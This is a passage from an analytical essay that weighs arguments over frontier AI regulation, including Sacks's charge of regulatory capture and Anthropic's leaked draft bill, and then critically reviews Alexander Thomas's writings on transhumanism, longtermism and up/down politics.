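David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls this plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him as saying that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't work for the many small custom models businesses use. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the damage their products do.

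Sacks and Thomas both think the big companies would gain, but Sacks fears rules heavy enough to crush small competitors, while Thomas fears rules that don't address the harm the big companies already do. Evidence for one concern therefore doesn't support the other. Sacks's objection also depends on how lawmakers define a frontier model, since a narrow definition would exempt the small models he mentions. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. If lawmakers extended the rules to small models, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

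Amodei's proposals on China are the part of his plan that would most obviously help his own company. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He argues that American companies could then slow down without losing their lead. He may be right, but these measures would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. He also acknowledges that safety has commercial value, because responsible practices help Anthropic recruit and sometimes win customers.

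The rest of the plan would have drawbacks for Anthropic. The company has already delayed training its next model from November to January, and has introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can do research on improving later ones. That wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei suggests for the law, so he is asking for a tougher rule than his company follows voluntarily. He argues that self-regulation fails if even one company defects.

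An earlier document gives more support to Thomas's suspicion. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the bill would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Outside evaluators could have certified themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have had to consider the harm to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the bill would probably make a model harder to block than it is under existing law.

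Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises his statement, in which he also said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were still too new to put into legal language. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was calling for the government to have the power to block models. It is not yet clear which of the two positions Anthropic's lobbyists will press for in Congress.

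In the draft, a company that talks a great deal about catastrophic risk proposed rules that suited it, as Thomas predicted. But the draft doesn't fit his account of how this would work. It explicitly left child safety laws and some others in place, and would mainly have weakened protections against catastrophe. The people who objected were AI safety advocates, who noticed what the company was doing because they cared about long-term danger, the concern that in his account is the distraction.

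Congress has given the companies neither kind of framework. VandeHei and Allen count eleven weeks without new laws between Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, and the end of November.

### Present harms and larger risks

There is a good case that safety rules and action on present harms support each other. A duty to report incidents quickly helps both people who worry about losing control of AI and people whose files an agent has opened. OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach, and an Australian 72-hour deadline that covered such cases would have made a large difference. Regulators also need independent experts, both to write safety rules and to act on present harms. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there should be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

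The overlap is only partial. An evaluator who checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon won't discover that a welfare office's software is rejecting the wrong applicants. Safety testing also won't reduce the electricity that data centres use. Governments have to deal with these harms separately, even if they have passed a safety law.

Thomas's remark that failure on present harms bodes ill for larger ones also suggests that the ability to handle one is linked to the ability to handle the other. The Medicare case gives this some support, since neither the company nor the government dealt quickly with a fairly minor breach. The case isn't conclusive, because governments may act faster on a danger that threatens everyone than on harm to people with little influence. But if both need the same capacity, whatever governments build to manage the larger risks should also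 help with the smaller ones. That is hard to reconcile with Thomas's suggestion that attention to one comes at the expense of the other.

His point about shared risk and private profit doesn't depend on the charge of distraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will earn its owners 100 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster with total losses of 1,000,000, of which the owners would bear 1,000. Their expected loss is 1 and the world's is 1,000, so they will release the model even though the world as a whole would be better off if they didn't. This is a strong argument for regulating frontier AI, and it gives governments a reason to pay attention to the risks that Thomas suspects companies of using to distract them.

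## From the essays to the book and the 2025 paper

Thomas built *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* around three concepts he had sketched in the 2017 essay. Each challenges one of the values that More and Vita-More profess.

| In the 2017 essay | In the book | Value under threat | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Competitive environments" | Transcendent Conformity (chapter 5) | Plurality | People have to enhance themselves in whatever ways capitalist competition rewards |
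| "Information authoritarianism" | Data Totalitarianism (chapters 3 and 4) | Questioning of knowledge | Companies and transhumanists try to turn everything, including people, into data they can predict and control |
| "Systemic dehumanisation" | Systemic Dehumanization (chapter 6) | Inclusivity | Inequality, automation and powerful technologies together make many human lives seem expendable |

In the essay, Thomas describes pressure from rivals to enhance yourself, and in the book he adds pressure from within. He follows the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who argues that people in market societies treat themselves as projects to improve, and so exploit themselves while feeling free. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg defends morphological freedom as a freedom from interference, but Thomas replies that such a right does nothing about pressures like these, which shape what people want.

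He is right about that, but the addition makes his claim harder to test. A student who takes a pill reluctantly counts as conforming, and so does one who takes it gladly, because competition has shaped what she wants. Thomas needs some way to tell a conditioned choice from a free one. He comes closest when he suggests that people who understand the pressures on them have more agency. Researchers could at least check whether such people choose differently.

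His best example of the concept comes from finance rather than changes to the body. Drawing on the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, he describes high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell faster than any person can react. Firms that trade at human speed lose to faster ones, so firms keep buying faster machines, and the competing algorithms sometimes cause sudden crashes. Hayles and Thomas think this contributes nothing to the real economy. That probably goes too far, since automated trading has also made shares cheaper to buy and sell. But the race for speed is a clear example of an advantage that disappears once everyone has it.

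In Data Totalitarianism, companies record what people do in order to predict it, then rearrange people's surroundings so that behaviour becomes easier to record and predict. "What gets measured, gets made," as Thomas puts it. The word "totalitarianism" is a little misleading, because he means obedience to markets, not to a dictator, and he says the attempt at total control is futile. Yet his most concrete example involves a state, the US, whose drones have hit wedding parties in Pakistan because a cluster of mobile phones outside a city looked like terrorist activity.

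Systemic Dehumanization changed the most. In 2017 Thomas feared that an elite might come to see redundant people as a security threat, and in the book he extends this fear to genocide. He adopts Louise Wise's definition of genocide as a "complex system that produces widespread social death", which develops over time and may be latent in societies where no killing has begun. He concedes that advanced capitalism may not yet show the "patterns of killings" that would alarm observers, but thinks that once it did, nobody could stop it. This is a reason for vigilance, but it also means that the absence of killing can't count against his claim. Some of his most alarming evidence comes from Fuller, who wrote in 2019 that transhumanists see ordinary people as "zombies" and listed killing them as one of two ways to deal with them, but the views of one provocative author are little evidence of what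 any company or government intends.

### A theory of capitalism

The essays contain little about how capitalism works. In chapter 2 of the book, Thomas names the features of capitalism that matter to his argument: it puts a price on everything useful, sets workers against owners, has to keep growing and forces everyone to compete. He uses the Marxist philosopher György Lukács's idea of reification, in which people come to see even their own abilities as things to own and sell. He also uses Herbert Marcuse's idea that efficiency becomes the test of everything, so that other values look irrational. This partly explains why efficiency would dominate a market in enhancements, which the 2017 essay left unexplained.

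The same chapter contains good evidence against the word "incompatible". For more than twenty years after 1945, Western governments managed demand to keep unemployment down, living standards rose, and Britain created the National Health Service. Thomas accepts that this settlement kept the conflict between workers and owners in check, and these countries were all capitalist. He adds that it didn't last. Inflation and unemployment rose together, and advocates of freer markets used the crisis to take back much of what workers had won.

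That history supports the weaker claim that capitalist countries can share their gains but owners will try to take them back. Thomas could reply that he means only advanced capitalism, the order that replaced the post-war settlement. But then a country could make enhancement fairer by returning to something like that settlement, without giving up capitalism. Hughes wants something close to this.

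### Longtermism

The book's other large addition is a critique of longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority or, in its radical version, the most important one. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the view from Bostrom's work on existential risk and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time.

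Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, means the loss of 10²⁹ potential lives, counting minds that run on computers. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because even a slight change in the odds of ever getting there outweighs any delay. In 2013 he wrote that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

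That reduction is a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the gain is 10²⁰ lives, so the calculation assumes a future with an expected 10⁴⁰ lives. The gain depends on that number. If the future held 10¹⁶ people, still more than a million times the present population, the same reduction would be worth one ten-thousandth of a life.

Thomas objects that Bostrom is quantifying the imaginary, since the figures assume that computers can host conscious minds. He also objects to what such figures permit, because next to 10⁴⁰ lives, a war or a climate disaster that leaves some survivors looks like a "mere ripple". Olle Häggström, whom Thomas counts as a longtermist, similarly complains that the sums remind him of the saying about breaking eggs to make an omelette, which people have used to excuse genocide.

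These objections are a serious problem for the radical version but only a minor one for the moderate version. Reducing the risk of imminent extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the people alive today, without counting future people or computers.

Thomas makes his strongest criticism of a passage by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more. Thomas agrees with the historian of existential risk Émile Torres that this kind of thinking supports white supremacist ideology. Beckstead's ranking of lives by productivity is ugly, and it would favour people in mostly white countries. But other things are rarely equal, because saving a life usually costs much less in a poor country, so a longtermist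 could accept Beckstead's claim and still send the money there. Thomas relies heavily on Torres and the philosopher Alice Crary in this part of the book, so their praise for the book on the publisher's author page is not independent support for what he says about longtermism.

### An ethic for technology

In chapter 7 Thomas tries to supply the "humane values" he called for in 2017, under the name Virtual Relational Anthropaporia. "Relational" adds a duty of compassion to the critical posthumanist view of humans as dependent beings. "Virtual", a term from the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, extends this concern to what may exist in the future. "Anthropaporia" joins the Greek words for "human" and "impasse". The impasse comes from the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who argued that people can't be free without reason, but that reason always carries a potential for domination.

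Adorno thought that we know very well what is inhuman, though he doubted that anyone could say what the absolute good is. Thomas therefore recommends precaution and resistance to inhuman outcomes instead of listing ultimate goods, and he redefines enhancement as a greater capacity for compassion.

Someone deciding whether to approve a brain implant would then have to ask who gains power over whom, what happens to people who refuse it, and what harm it will do to other species and later generations, as well as whether it is safe and whether patients want it. She would consult the people it affects and accept that her conclusion could be wrong. If the implant seemed likely to lead to inhuman treatment, she would presumably have to reject it, however large the benefits.

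Thomas doesn't think compassion alone is enough. Pearce has said he would press a button that instantly destroyed all sentient life, because it would end suffering. Thomas thinks compassion becomes inhuman when one person is certain enough to decide for everyone, so his ethic clearly rules out pressing the button.

Most decisions are less clear. Suppose a drug would give people ten more healthy years, but developing it would require painful experiments on thousands of monkeys. Compassion for the patients conflicts with compassion for the monkeys, and Thomas offers no way to weigh them. He distrusts calculations of benefit and harm because powerful people decide what goes into them. Precaution doesn't resolve the conflict, since delay also harms patients. He doesn't say who should decide, or how likely an inhuman outcome must be before a project has to stop. Critical posthumanists often defend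 this kind of openness because fixed rules can become dogma, but a regulator still has to decide whether to allow the experiments.

Thomas's ethic also has something in common with Bostrom's. Thomas quotes Adorno's view that progress today means "simply the prevention and avoidance of total catastrophe", and Bostrom's maxim is "Minimize existential risk!" Adorno was thinking of Auschwitz, which was a catastrophe whatever happened afterwards, whereas in Bostrom's calculations an atrocity matters mainly if it keeps humanity from reaching its future. But extinction would be a catastrophe on either view, so Thomas has reason to take it seriously under his own ethic.

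### What reviewers made of the book

Rojas-Cortés (2024), in *Thomas, A. (2024). The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, welcomes a systematic argument that doesn't depend on human nature. He thinks appeals to human nature fail once a technology works, and the entrepreneurs who own it ignore complaints "reminiscent of the Vatican". Thomas does avoid such appeals. He accepts that humans change and deliberately gives little space to conservatives who defend human dignity against enhancement.

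But the entrepreneurs can ignore Thomas too, because an immanent critique works only on people who hold the values it appeals to. It may trouble More and Vita-More, but it can't show that an investor who has never professed inclusivity is being inconsistent.

Szczęch's longer review in Polish, *Alexander Thomas, The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2025), is more critical. It argues that corporate power isn't total, because open-source projects act as a counterweight and the European Union regulates online platforms and AI. Thomas could answer that he describes a drive for total control and expects it to fail. He also acknowledges that countries practise different forms of capitalism, but he makes little use of the differences, and Szczęch is right that the criticism fits America better than Europe.

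Szczęch also points out that competition has helped people live longer and better lives. Thomas himself mentions that average life expectancy has doubled in the last few centuries. He argues in chapter 7 that progress of one kind doesn't guarantee progress of another. That is true, but it doesn't determine how much growth to give up to prevent harm. It is also unclear how much competition contributed, since governments paid for many of the sewers and vaccination campaigns that kept people alive.

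Another objection, from Szczęch, is that Thomas uses "transhumanism" too broadly and leaves out Euro-transhumanism, a branch that appeared around 2022 and allows more room for individual choice. Thomas defends his broad usage by arguing that looking only at self-declared transhumanists would miss much of the thinking that matters. Szczęch finds the older movement too collective, while Thomas finds it too individualistic. Each could cite an example, since Savulescu would make moral enhancement compulsory and Sandberg would leave enhancement to the individual. This range of views lends some support to Szczęch's objection.

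Szczęch asks whether Thomas wants a plurality of views, values or attitudes. Thomas gives a scattered answer in the book. He mostly means values and ways of living, for other species as well as humans, and he thinks values must leave room for other values, even conflicting ones. He doesn't explain how much room a plural society should leave for people who sincerely want to be enhanced.

Szczęch's last major complaint is that the proposed ethic amounts to a few general statements. This is a little unfair, because chapter 7 explains at length where the ethic comes from, but the ethic wouldn't give someone much help in making a decision.

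### Up and down politics

Fuller and Lipinska predicted that future politics would divide people into up and down instead of left and right. Up-wingers want to use technology to overcome natural limits, while down-wingers stress caution and dependence on the Earth. Thomas called this division a false dichotomy in 2017, and in the book he wrote that it was "spurious and simplistic" to think that nothing else was at stake. Yet he bases his analysis on the division in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025), because he thinks up-wing ideas have become highly influential in big technology companies and the US government.

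The idea goes back to the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. In 1973 he classed conservatives, liberals and left-wing radicals as "down" because they all tried to improve life within the human predicament rather than escape it. Following Dan Zimmer, Thomas traces the modern versions of both wings to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Up-wingers learned from it to see life as information processing, so they prize intelligence, while down-wingers learned to see life as a web of complex systems, so they prize wisdom.

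Thomas groups the up-wing ideas popular among technology billionaires under "hierarchy, exit and scale". Scale means using a vast imagined future to make present suffering look small, as he thinks longtermists do. Exit means escaping ageing, taxes or democratic government, perhaps in space or in a bunker. The most political form of exit is neoreaction, a movement whose best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, wants to replace democracies with small private states run by chief executives or monarchs.

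Hierarchy means ranking people, above all by intelligence. Thomas summed up his complaint in his 2025 interview with The Good Robot, saying that transhumanism reduces life to information processing and intelligence, "a kind of IQ fetishism". The complaint fits the Australian writer Elise Bohan. Thomas reports in the book that she rejects a universal basic income partly because almost half of humanity has an IQ below 100. Test designers set the average IQ at 100, so about half of any typical population will score below it, however clever people become. But the complaint doesn't fit Pearce, whose main concern is suffering.

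Some links between these ideas and powerful people are well documented. Musk called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". The investor Marc Andreessen named the neoreactionary Nick Land among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Patri Friedman, whom Thomas lists among the developers of neoreaction, served on the board of Humanity+. Thomas also identifies the investor Peter Thiel as Yarvin's benefactor.

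It is much harder to show that the ideas changed what a government did. Thomas writes that Yarvin's slogan "Retire All Government Employees" "seemingly inspired" DOGE, the body through which Musk cut the federal workforce. DOGE's cuts do resemble the slogan, but many American conservatives wanted a smaller government long before Yarvin. Thomas also repeats the claim that Yarvin provides the intellectual basis for Vice President J. D. Vance's ideology, but even if that is true, it doesn't explain any particular decision.

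Thomas quotes an anonymous memorandum dated 5 February 2025 to support the claim that Musk was taking over the government in line with neoreactionary aims. He attributes it to government whistleblowers, though the headline of a newspaper article he cites calls them Silicon Valley whistleblowers. Readers can't judge what the memorandum's unnamed writers were in a position to know. The writers warned that the White House might become captive to Musk's demands, but Thomas himself mentions that Musk and Trump later fell out, which is hard to reconcile with a captive White House.

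Up-wingers also disagree about policy. Longtermists want governments to help make AI safe. Effective accelerationists, with whom Andreessen identifies, want AGI as fast as possible and without regulation, and his manifesto lists existential risk among its "enemies". Hughes, also an up-winger, wants the state to share enhancements with everyone. Thomas calls the alliance with Trump "up-right", and its politics are more right-wing than up-wing.

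He seems to recognise this, since he ends by urging down-wingers to reject up and down as the political poles of the future. He says that people will still have to argue about power, justice and equality, and that they don't have to choose between technological progress and giving up technology. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2017. An axis can help describe what some people believe without being a good guide to politics as a whole.

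In this paper, Thomas no longer judges transhumanists by the three values of More and Vita-More. Andreessen counts sustainability and social responsibility among his enemies too, so there is little point in telling him that his project will betray them. Thomas has to show such opponents that the values are right, which makes the vagueness of his ethic a bigger problem. He doesn't develop the ethic here, but repeats his admission from the book that critical posthumanists are often better at describing the world than at saying what to do about it.

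Thomas also concedes that authoritarian politicians win popular support with nationalism, hostility to immigrants and promises of retribution, not with transhumanism. If he is right, persuading people to reject transhumanism would do little to weaken the governments he fears.
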